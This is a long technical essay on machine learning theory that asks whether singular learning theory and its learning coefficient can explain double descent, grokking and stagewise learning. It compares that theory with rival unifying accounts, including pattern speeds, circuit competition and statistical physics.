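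The same penalty gives exactly the average prediction of a Bayesian learner whose prior assigns each of the 100 coefficients a variance of 0.01, so that their squares sum to about 1. The peak therefore occurs for a learner that has no preference among coefficient vectors except when several fit perfectly, but not for a Bayesian learner with a sensible prior.

Nakkiran and colleagues found much the same result outside linear regression. They passed images of clothing through 500 random ReLU units and trained only the output weights. Test error had a peak when plotted against the number of training examples, and a well-chosen penalty removed it.

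None of this requires a singular model, since the regression is regular. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) calls the machinery of singular learning theory "mostly unnecessary" for regular models.

Singularity doesn't help to explain the peak, even though the model arguably behaves like a singular one when there are fewer than 100 examples. With n < 100 examples, the data don't determine the coefficients, and the training loss is flat in 100 − n directions. *Double Descent* (2024) treats the subject as one of estimating such nonidentifiable parameters. But the learning coefficient of the training loss is n/2 up to 100 examples and 50 afterwards, so it rises from 25 at n = 50 to 45 at n = 90 and then levels off at 50 without peaking.

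The peak near 100 examples comes from directions in which the training loss is almost flat, because the learner has to move a long way along them to fit a little noise. Exactly flat directions do no harm, because the shortest solution doesn't move along them. λ depends on the number of directions in which the loss rises, but not on how steeply it rises. In the free energy of a regular model, the steepness enters only through the constant term, so λ log n leaves out the quantity that produces the peak.

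### Switches between phases only lower the error

For a Bayesian learner, the error and the free energy are two views of the same curve. In *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024), Watanabe gives the relation

expected error at n = E[Fₙ₊₁] − E[Fₙ] − S,

where S is the entropy of the data, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. The error is thus the slope of the expected free energy, minus a constant. It can only rise with n where the free-energy curve bends upward.

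Watanabe also shows that when there are several phases, the free energy is approximately the lowest of their separate free energies:

Fₙ ≈ the minimum over phases k of (n L_k + λ_k log n).

Each expression in brackets is a straight line plus a multiple of log n, so it is concave in n. The minimum of several concave curves is also concave, and its slope drops at each kink where one curve takes over from another. The slope, and so to this order the error, therefore never rises as n grows, however many phases there are and whether λ goes up or down at the switches. Adding a constant to each phase's free energy, for example to represent the prior, doesn't change the argument.

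In the two-phase example, the error falls by about 70% at the switch, from 0.0124 to 0.0036. The drop is this large because the posterior switches late. The more accurate phase would have predicted better beyond 500 samples, the point at which 0.01 + 10/n equals 15/n. But the posterior minimises nL + λ log n, while the error is the excess loss plus λ/n, and Watanabe notes that the two criteria generally pick different solutions. The error would rise suddenly at the switch only if the posterior switched before 500 samples.

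An exact version of this result needs neither λ nor a large n. If we average the error over truths drawn from the learner's own prior, an extra example can't make an optimal learner's average error worse, because the learner could always ignore it. Nakkiran and colleagues call this trivial, and use it to explain why their own theorem, which holds for every fixed set of true coefficients, is stronger. This exact result means that the step down is a property of Bayesian learning in general. Singular learning theory adds an estimate of the size and position of the steps.

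### Ways to restore a peak

The argument from the minimum over phases is a leading-order calculation, so the terms it drops could bend the curve upward. One of them, −(m − 1) log log n, does have this effect. For the loss a²b², with λ = 1/2 and m = 2, it outweighs the main term up to about 15 samples. That is far too few for the formula to be reliable, and the effect disappears as n grows.

Variation between datasets is another possible cause of a peak. The measured gap in loss varies, so some datasets trigger the switch earlier than others, but averaging over them mostly turns the sharp step into a gradual slope. If we treat the variation as Gaussian, the average error could rise near the switch only if the standard deviation of the total log-likelihood gap exceeded about 83, the sum of the two advantages of 41.7 that balance there. When the more accurate phase contains the truth and the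 two phases make similar predictions, the standard deviation is only about √(2 × 41.7), or 9. Ordinary sampling variation is therefore about nine times too small to create a peak in this example.

A wrong model is more promising. Nakkiran points out that when a linear model is fitted to a nonlinear truth, even error that doesn't come from variance can grow with more data. Nakkiran and colleagues also constructed a case where a second example increases the error even with the best ridge penalty. Each example has two inputs, only one of which is active. In 98% of examples the first is active and the label is always 1. In the other 2% the second is active and the label is +20 or −20 at random. The best penalty gives an excess error below 0.157 with one example and above 0.179 with two. The first input needs a small penalty and the second a large one, but ridge regression applies the same penalty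 to both. The model is wrong here because it assumes the noise is equal everywhere.

A badly chosen prior can bring back the peak in the original regression. Suppose the prior gives each coefficient a variance of 1 instead of 0.01. The squared error of the learner's average prediction is then about 0.75 at 50 examples, 2.4 at 100 and 0.25 at 200, by the same large-dimension approximation as before. This error curve is almost the same as the one for the learner without a prior.

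But a Bayesian learner also gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and the theory measures the quality of the whole predictive distribution. By this measure, the same learner's error falls from roughly 2.2 at 50 examples to 1.3 at 100 and 0.35 at 200. At 100 examples its best guesses are poor, but it assigns them a correspondingly large uncertainty. The peak appears when we keep the best guess and discard the uncertainty, as engineers do when they use the single set of weights from a training run.

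Something similar may happen in *Spherical Boltzmann machines* (2026), which solves a model of learning exactly and finds a double-descent profile around a genuine phase transition. The paper averages the errors of single models drawn from a distribution instead of measuring the error of their combined prediction, so its result doesn't conflict with the argument above. It derives the peak from random matrix theory, without using a learning coefficient.

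### Many samples or many dimensions

Watanabe's theorems also cover some learners that are not strictly Bayesian. If the learner raises the likelihood to a power β, so that a large β concentrates the posterior near the best-fitting parameters, the expected error becomes

excess loss + (1/n) × [(λ − ν)/β + ν],

where the singular fluctuation ν measures how much the posterior's predictions for the training examples still vary. In the regression example, λ and ν are both 50, so the predicted error is 50/n for every β. This includes the limit of very large β, which is ordinary least squares.

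For least squares with more than 101 examples we know the exact error, which in the same units is 50/(n − 101).

| Examples n | Exact error | Formula for large n, 50/n |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | 5.6 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.51 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 0.056 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.00505 | 0.00500 |

Even for the right estimator, the formula is off by a factor of twelve near the peak, at 110 examples, but is nearly exact at 10,000. The theorem applies as n grows without limit while the number of parameters stays fixed, and the peak occurs when n is too small for that limit to be a good approximation.

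Theories of double descent use a different limit, in which n and the number of parameters grow together at a fixed ratio. According to *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020), physicists studying learning had already expressed sample size relative to model complexity, and Manfred Opper and colleagues used this approach for one of the first theoretical results on double descent.

Singular learning theory has no equivalent of this limit. Watanabe writes that one can take the limit for a linear function of the inputs, but that it may not exist for layered networks with complicated singularities. He calls the large-scale behaviour of these networks an important problem for future work. In the same review, he warns that even a huge dataset is far from infinite for a deep network, a point close to Vaintrob's objection. Deriving a peak near n = d from the theory would require a new theorem.

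The term "phase transition" can hide this gap, because a reader who meets it in both physics and singular learning theory could easily think it describes the same event. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) lists the point where a model can just fit its training data as a phase transition, "marked by diverging estimator variance". That is a fair description of the regression at 100 examples, but no phase replaces another there, since the model has only one optimal solution throughout. The physics theory is also unfinished. *Statistical Mechanics of Double Descent in Deep Learning*, a conference talk, proposes a theory of double descent in terms of phase transitions, on the premise that the field still lacks one.

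### What singular learning theorists have claimed

Nobody seems to have published a derivation of the sample-wise peak from singular learning theory. The most likely places to find one are a 2020 conference talk and a 2024 review. The talk, Nagayasu and Watanabe's *Bayesian learning curve*, derived how the error and the free energy behave when several different distributions fit the truth equally well, but its abstract doesn't mention double descent. Watanabe's review describes how the posterior jumps from one neighbourhood to another as the sample grows, and lists this among the difficulties for AI alignment, but doesn't connect the jumps with double descent.

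Aoyagi (2025) makes the most direct claim in *Singular leaning coefficients and efficiency in learning theory*, writing that exact values of λ for deep linear networks have "been shown to explain" double descent. Aoyagi describes double descent as a simultaneous decrease of training and generalization error, which is only the last part of the curve. The relevant result is that λ falls as a network gets more layers.

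We can use Aoyagi's formula to measure this effect. Take a linear network without bias terms that has ten inputs, ten outputs and ten units in every hidden layer, and that has to learn to output zero. λ is 50 with one weight matrix, 37.5 with two and 27.5 with ten, even though the number of weights grows from 100 to 1,000. At 1,000 samples, the expected error of a Bayesian learner falls from 0.05 with one matrix to 0.0275 with ten.

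This is a good explanation of why a larger model needn't generalise worse. However, it predicts steady improvement with depth, without the rise in test error that comes before the second descent. The improvement also depends on the target, since λ is 50 at every depth if the correct function uses all ten modes. *DSLT 2. Why Neural Networks Obey Occam's Razor*, a later post in Carroll's online introduction, also emphasises the improvement, citing double descent as evidence that "bigger is better" for neural networks and offering singular learning theory as a way to understand why.

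### Adding parameters instead of examples

In the model-size version of double descent, the dataset stays the same while the model grows. Nakkiran and colleagues studied a case nearly as simple as the first one. The outcome depends on many inputs, but the model receives only d random combinations of them, and it grows as d increases.

For example, suppose there are 400 inputs and 100 training examples, with the same signal and noise as before. The expected error, again excluding the noise in new labels, is 1.25 with 20 combinations, 11.0 with 90, 11.6 with 110, 1.5 with 200 and 0.83 with all 400. The largest model has the lowest error of these, although it has four times as many parameters as training examples.

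These models are all regular, with λ = d/2. From the smallest to the largest, λ grows from 10 to 200, while the error rises and then falls below its starting value. The second descent here therefore can't come from a falling learning coefficient, as it might in Aoyagi's deep networks. Instead, as d grows, the model leaves out less of the signal, and the omitted signal acts as additional noise. Beyond 100 combinations, the model also has increasing freedom to fit the labels with short coefficient vectors. *Double Descent* emphasizes the first effect, calling the phenomenon "really about under fitting, rather than over fitting".

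Tuning the penalty also removes the peak in test error as model size grows. Nakkiran and colleagues proved this for the random combinations, and found that test error was largely monotonic in size for convolutional networks trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. The best amount of weight decay depended on the network's size.

### A new label for the axis

Perhaps the number of parameters is simply the wrong thing to plot. Chen, Chang and Chaudhari (2023), in *Learning Capacity*, replaced it with a measure of effective dimension,

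C(N) = −N² × dU/dN,

where U is the average test loss and N the number of examples. It measures how fast the loss falls as data arrive, and is the counterpart of heat capacity in thermodynamics. If the test loss is a constant plus λ/N, as the theory says for large N, then C equals λ. For many of their deep networks, C was only about 2% of the number of weights, and when they plotted test loss against C, the double descent was gone.

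The new plot explains less than it first seems to, so it doesn't give singular learning theory the unification it needs. For large N, the definition of C makes the excess test loss equal to C/N. Two models with capacities of 200 and 400, trained on 10,000 examples, must then have excess losses of 0.02 and 0.04. Plotting excess loss against capacity at a fixed N therefore gives a straight line for any set of models. With fewer examples the relation isn't automatic, but C still comes from the slope of the same test-loss curve. To explain the peak, we would need to know, without relying on test losses, why C is large for middle-sized models.

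The method also can't be used on the sample-wise peak. Differences between noisy test losses are hard to estimate, so Chen, Chang and Chaudhari fitted smooth curves to the losses. In one version they required the test loss to fall and the capacity to rise as N grows, and in the other they assumed that C follows an S-shaped curve. Neither version allows the test loss to rise with more data. Without these constraints, the regression example would have a capacity of about −5,400 at 90 examples, which is hard to interpret as the effective dimension of a model with 100 parameters.

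The same constraints would hide a Bayesian phase transition. In the two-phase example, the error drops so quickly at 4,167 samples that C rises to about 350, although the two phases have λ = 10 and λ = 15. Similarly, a melting material absorbs heat without getting warmer. Without the constraints, C could therefore help detect the transitions that singular learning theory predicts, if someone could measure the test loss accurately enough.

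Chen, Chang and Chaudhari provide some independent support for the measure. They show that C is mathematically close to an effective dimension from PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds a learner's error by how far its posterior has moved from its prior. That dimension depends on the curvature of the training loss, not on test data.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, uses a curvature-based measure of this kind, which roughly counts the directions in parameter space that the data constrain. Wilson shows that this count closely tracks the second descent among models with low training loss, both for a deep image network and for a linear model with random features. The calculation doesn't use the test loss, so the two could have disagreed, which makes their agreement better evidence than the plot against C.

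Wilson's explanation is that large models combine great flexibility with a soft preference for simple solutions. Under one of the bounds behind it, the expected error is at most the training error plus a term that depends on how far one can compress the trained model. For a classifier that compresses to 10,000 bits and was trained on 50,000 examples, that term is about 0.26, regardless of the number of weights. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports a related Bayesian account by Polson and Sokolov, in which the marginal likelihood penalises complexity automatically. The free energy is minus the logarithm of the marginal likelihood, so this account shares its central quantity with singular learning theory but doesn't rely on singularities.

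These ideas make the second descent much less surprising, but they explain less about the peak. A bound that is loose at some model size doesn't force the error to be high there. And in the sample-wise regression, effective dimension rises steadily through the peak, while the unpenalised learner's error more than triples and then falls again. If we count directions on the scale set by the best penalty, the effective dimension is about 36 at 50 examples, 57 at 90, 65 at 110 and 82 at 200.

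### Two peaks that look alike

Double descent has more than one cause, according to *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting* (d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli, 2020), which matters when asking whether it shares a cause with grokking. In linear regression, the error peaks when the number of examples equals the number of inputs, D. In nonlinear networks, it peaks when the number of examples is close to the number of parameters, P. Researchers had often treated the two peaks as the same because each occurs where the model is just able to fit its training data.

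To separate them, d'Ascoli and colleagues used a network with a fixed random first layer and a trainable second layer. When D = 100, P = 1,000 and the noise is much stronger than the signal, the test error peaks near 100 examples and again near 1,000. They saw the same two peaks when they trained all the layers of a small network by gradient descent.

| | Peak at N = D | Peak at N = P |
|---|---|---|
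| Source | Noise in the labels only | Noise in the labels and the random initial weights |
| Without label noise | Disappears | Remains |
| Stronger penalty | Little effect | Suppresses it |
| Averaging networks with different random weights | Little effect | Suppresses it |
| During training | Forms early | Forms late |

The right penalty removed the peak entirely in the regression result, but a penalty has only a weak effect on the first peak here because these networks are nonlinear. Their hidden units respond partly in proportion to the input and partly in a way that behaves like independent noise. Near 100 examples, the noise-like part keeps some directions from being almost flat, much as a penalty would, so adding an explicit penalty changes little. Near 1,000 examples, nothing prevents this flatness, and the error peaks sharply.

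Interventions showed that the two peaks have different causes. Researchers would have concluded that the peaks shared a cause if they had compared only their shapes and positions. Grokking, stagewise learning and double descent resemble each other much less than these two peaks do, and few experiments so far have applied the same intervention to more than one of them.

A single calculation for the random-feature network yields both peaks and shows why they respond differently, so the result isn't an argument against unification in general. But the learning coefficient can't account for the peaks or their difference. With the first layer fixed, the network is a regular model with 1,000 trainable weights, so λ is 500 at both peaks and everywhere between them.

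## Other theories that unify the same phenomena

Several theories unify grokking and double descent without using the learning coefficient λ. One of the earliest relies mainly on the idea that networks learn some patterns faster than others.

### Fast and slow patterns

In *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, Xander Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger treat a network as a set of patterns, such as a memorised list of answers or a general rule. At step t, pattern i gets a training example right with probability

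pᵢ(t) = γᵢ / (1 + exp(−αᵢ(t − bᵢ))),

where αᵢ is the pattern's learning speed, bᵢ is the step at which it is half learned, and γᵢ is its final success rate. The network gets a training example right if any pattern does. A fourth number, gᵢ, says how well the pattern generalises.

Three patterns are enough to reproduce the test accuracy curves of both double descent and grokking. The network first learns a heuristic that generalises well, then an overfitting pattern that generalises badly, and much later a slow pattern that generalises well. If the heuristic works on many examples, test accuracy rises, falls and rises again, which is epoch-wise double descent. If the heuristic is nearly useless and the slow pattern is perfect, the result is grokking.

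The model also has to assume that the network prefers the slow pattern. Where several patterns fit an example, the model averages how well they generalise, so a network with a perfect rule and a useless memorised table would stay at 50% test accuracy. Davies and colleagues get it to 100% by labelling the rule "preferred". Singular learning theory could explain this preference, since networks are supposed to favour solutions with a lower LLC.

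They also made a new prediction that, if model size plays the same role as training time, grokking should appear as networks get larger. They trained transformers of different widths on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps each. As width increased, the networks first fit the training set without generalising, and generalised only at larger widths. The prediction held, but it concerned only the shape of the curve. It also depended on an extra assumption, because the equation contains training time, t, but not model size.

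The account does poorly on the exclusion test. Its three patterns have 12 adjustable parameters in total, and its equations mainly rule out a fall in training accuracy. It does better on the intervention test, because similar interventions affect both double descent and grokking. Reinhard Heckel and Fatih Yilmaz eliminated epoch-wise double descent by adjusting the step sizes of different layers so that their learning curves lined up. Ziming Liu and colleagues sped up grokking by giving the embedding layer a higher learning rate than the decoder. Weight decay is harder to explain, since it can stop a network from learning slow features in double-descent experiments but speeds up generalisation in grokking. Davies and colleagues speculate that weight decay hinders memorisation.

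The paper on the pattern model does not cover stagewise learning, although the model's equation would suit it. In a deep linear network, a mode of strength s that starts at a₀ follows the same curve, with γ = s, α = 2s and b = log(s/a₀ − 1)/(2s). The training equations therefore determine γ, α and b, which are free parameters in the pattern model.

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) attributes the two speeds to different parts of the network. The earlier layers build an internal representation, and the last layer, or readout, turns it into an answer. The paper measures the representation's quality by how few random dimensions it can be projected onto with the classes still separable. In grokking on several algorithmic tasks, between 5% and 50% of the improvement in this measure on test examples came before test accuracy started to rise. The upper end of that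 range looks more like gradual progress than a switch between two phases.

They also studied epoch-wise double descent in a network trained with some wrong labels. The representation got worse for a while, and the double descent disappeared when they removed the wrong labels. In grokking, the representation kept improving but lagged behind the readout. The same measurements are therefore useful for both phenomena, but they suggest different causes.

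### Circuits that memorise and circuits that add

Huang and colleagues extended the circuit-efficiency explanation of grokking to networks of different sizes, using one-layer transformers trained on addition modulo 113. According to this explanation, weight decay favours computing the sums over memorising the answers once the training set exceeds a critical size.

They first measured how many training examples a network needs to generalise and how many it can memorise. A network of width 64 needed about 3,000 examples to generalise almost perfectly, while one of width 32 needed about 4,000. In a separate experiment with random answers, wider networks could memorise more examples. The first number falls with width and the second rises, so the two curves cross and divide a plot of model size against data size into four zones.

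| Size of the training set | What the network does | Name of the zone |
|---|---|---|
| Too large to memorise | Memorises part of it, then partly generalises | Progression |
| Small enough to memorise, below the critical size | Only memorises | Ungrokking |
| Close to the critical size | Generalises late and in part | Semi-grokking |
| Small enough to memorise, above the critical size | Memorises, then generalises | Grokking |

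On this map, double descent in model size should occur only with small training sets. As the network gets wider, it passes from progression to ungrokking and then towards grokking, so its accuracy on new sums rises, falls and rises again. With a large training set, it goes straight from progression to grokking.

Huang and colleagues tested this with 15 widths from 4 to 100 and 11 random seeds for each setting. With 2,600 examples, accuracy on new sums fell to zero at widths between 24 and 40. With 3,000 examples, it dipped less deeply, at widths between 28 and 36, and with 4,000 or 5,000 it did not dip.

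Measurements of grokking predicted where double descent would occur, but this result on the carry-over test is probably weaker than it looks, because 21 of the 60 settings had already appeared in the experiments that measured the critical sizes. Those experiments had shown that networks of width 32 fail with 2,600 examples and that wider ones do better with more data. The more informative new result is that some smaller networks, which can't memorise everything, generalise better than medium-sized ones.

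A second, more independent prediction was that making the rule harder to learn should raise the critical size and deepen the dip. Huang and colleagues replaced a + b with (a + b)² and kept 3,000 examples. The dip became more pronounced, with accuracy falling to zero at width 24. They assumed that memorisation remained equally difficult, but squaring reduces the number of possible answers from 113 to 57, so each answer takes about 15% fewer bits to store. Easier memorisation would also favour a deeper dip, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of a harder rule.

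The map doesn't explain the sample-wise peak, where a network of fixed size becomes less accurate as examples are added. The experiments also contain no label noise, which the peak in linear regression requires.

Huang and colleagues don't discuss learning in stages either. Their third phenomenon is abilities that emerge only in large models. When they added subtraction problems with random answers to a set of addition problems, a network had to be about 1,570 times larger to learn addition. But their map does include a distinction similar to the one between Type A and Type B transitions. The weights grow as the training loss falls in progression, whereas in grokking they shrink after the network has fit the data.

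### Could the LLC measure efficiency?

If so, circuit competition and singular learning theory would be the same explanation at two levels. The circuits would be the competing parts of the network, and the LLC would measure the complexity that determines which circuit dominates.

But weight size can change while λ stays the same. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b. The squared weights must sum to at least 2 for the network to multiply by 1, and to at least 200 for it to multiply by 100. In both cases λ is 1/2, because only one direction in weight space raises the loss. The two measures could still rank a memorising circuit and an adding circuit in the same order.

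The two studies seem to disagree about the critical size of the training set. Panickssery and Vaintrob's estimates of λ suggested a threshold near 8p examples (904 for p = 113). Huang and colleagues' networks needed three to four times as many.

The dependence on width is more informative. Cullen and colleagues found that the LLC of networks that had learned to add grew in proportion to their width. If each memorised example still adds about 1 to λ, a wider network should need more data before adding becomes the simpler solution. Huang and colleagues found that wider networks need less data. This doesn't refute singular learning theory, because the amount each memorised example adds to λ might also grow with width, and the experiments used different architectures. A fair test would be to measure the LLCs of the memorising and adding solutions in Huang and colleagues' networks.

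*The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* reviews reports of networks whose weights grew while they generalised, in some cases without weight decay. Small weights can't easily explain these runs. Nobody seems to have checked whether the LLC fell during them while the training loss stayed flat. If it did, the LLC would be a better measure of the networks' simplification than the weight norm.

### Phase diagrams and order parameters

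Physicists describe a phase transition with an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one phase and large in the other. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets out what grokking would need to count as a phase transition. The order parameter should reflect the mechanism and not just test accuracy. The change should also get sharper as the network, dataset or amount of computation grows, so a steep curve from one small network isn't enough.

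Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel made one of the most detailed attempts in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they derived an effective potential, similar to a free energy, for a network learning modular addition. The potential has two minima. As regularisation or training time increases, the stable minimum switches from one to the other and the order parameter jumps. They also found hysteresis, which is a more specific prediction than a sudden rise in accuracy. Hysteresis means that the state depends on the direction from which the system approaches the transition.

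Statistical physics covers all three phenomena, but mostly with separate models. Huang and Deng class the threshold behind double descent as a phase transition, but they call the change from lazy training to feature learning only a "symmetry-breaking-like crossover". Some researchers identify this change with grokking, and whether it is sharp depends on the model. Other physicists have studied plateaus in training since the 1990s. The word "phase" also varies in meaning. The phase diagram in *Towards Understanding Grokking* (2022) groups training runs by outcome, while a phase in singular learning theory is a region of parameter space.

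Physics has a strict test of whether two phase transitions belong to the same universality class, which is whether they share critical exponents. In linear regression, the error from fitted noise grows roughly as one over the distance from the interpolation threshold, an exponent of 1. Žunkovič and Ilievski derive exact exponents for their solvable models of grokking and compare them with simulations of a network learning cellular automata. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* compares exponents for grokking and double descent and claims that the two belong to different universality classes. The comparison uses only a linear model of double descent, but if the claim is right, calling both phenomena phase transitions hides a real difference between them.

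Gning and Dohmatob's model, which has one useful feature and d random ones, comes closer to deriving grokking and double descent together. During the grokking delay, the squared length of the weights on the random features is about d/(n − d − 1), where n is the number of examples. The same factor multiplies the noise in least squares beyond the double-descent peak.

With 360 random features, this factor is 9.2 at 400 examples and 0.1 at 4,000. A large value means the useful feature has to grow further before it outweighs the random ones, and the useful feature also grows more slowly near the threshold. With the same settings as before, reaching 95% test accuracy takes about 4,200 units of time with 400 examples and about 340 with 4,000. For the perfect solution, λ is 180.5 in both cases, so it can't account for the difference.

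This theory passes the derivation test for grokking and the double-descent peak, and the useful feature grows by the same equation as a single stage in a deep linear network. But the model is very simple, and the network is given the useful feature instead of having to discover it. Gning and Dohmatob also distinguish grokking from plateaus in training error. They point out that an explanation of grokking has to account for why test performance stays poor once training accuracy is high.

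### Choosing between unifications

*Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) lists several other candidate frameworks and finds no consensus on the mechanism when the training data contain noise. The main frameworks cover slightly different sets of facts.

| Framework | Grokking | Double descent | Learning in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern speeds | Yes | Over training steps; over model size by analogy | Not discussed |
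| Representation and readout | Yes | Over training steps | Not discussed |
| Circuit competition | Yes | Over model size | Not discussed |
| Statistical physics | In solvable models | Over samples and model size | In separate models |
| Singular learning theory | Preference, but not the delay | No derivation of the peak | Yes, if training resembles Bayesian learning |

If unifying these phenomena is a reason to believe one of these theories, it is a reason to believe all of them. Suppose that four unifying theories each start with a probability of 1%, and that the hypothesis that the phenomena have separate causes starts with 96%. If the observed curves are 100 times as probable under each unifying theory as under separate causes, each theory rises to about 20% and the four together to about 81%. The curves would then favour a common explanation, but no one of the four over the others. The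 real increase is probably much smaller, because researchers built these theories after seeing most of the curves.

Singular learning theory has some advantages over the other theories. Watanabe's free-energy formula is a theorem, while the 2022 pattern model is a sketch with adjustable curves. Researchers can estimate an LLC for almost any network, including a language model, but they have no general way to list a network's patterns or measure their speeds in advance. Singular learning theory also applies to Bayesian models unrelated to these three phenomena. These are good reasons to take it seriously, but they don't depend on whether it explains grokking or double descent. The rival theories also have advantages. Circuit competition predicted where double descent would appear, and the training equations give the length of a delay.

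In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) say that such a theory should be fundamental, mathematical, predictive, comprehensive, intuitive, useful and humble. By "fundamental" they mean starting from a first-principles description of training, and singular learning theory is weakest on this criterion. By "comprehensive" they mean giving a single picture of training, hidden representations and final weights, which is a different aim from fitting one formula to several learning curves.

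They don't treat grokking, double descent and stagewise learning as one problem. Their standard model of stepwise learning is the deep linear network, which is linear in its inputs but not in its weights, while for double descent they use networks that are linear in their weights but not in their inputs. They write that "no unified framework has emerged" for networks that are nonlinear in both.

Simon and colleagues consider the competing programmes "essentially all complementary", and say that singular learning theory has the same goal as their own programme but uses different tools. They are partly right. For example, they class Rubin and colleagues' physics account as a Bayesian study of wide networks, which means it starts from a posterior, as singular learning theory does. But theories are complementary only as long as their predictions agree, and few researchers have looked for cases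 where they disagree.

One of their open questions could provide such a case. They ask whether deep learning minimises some notion of complexity, and if so, whether it is "Kolmogorov, circuit, weight norm, or something else". The learning coefficient is a candidate for "something else". To compare it with weight norm, researchers could measure both in networks of different widths and check which one predicts how much data each network needs before it groks.
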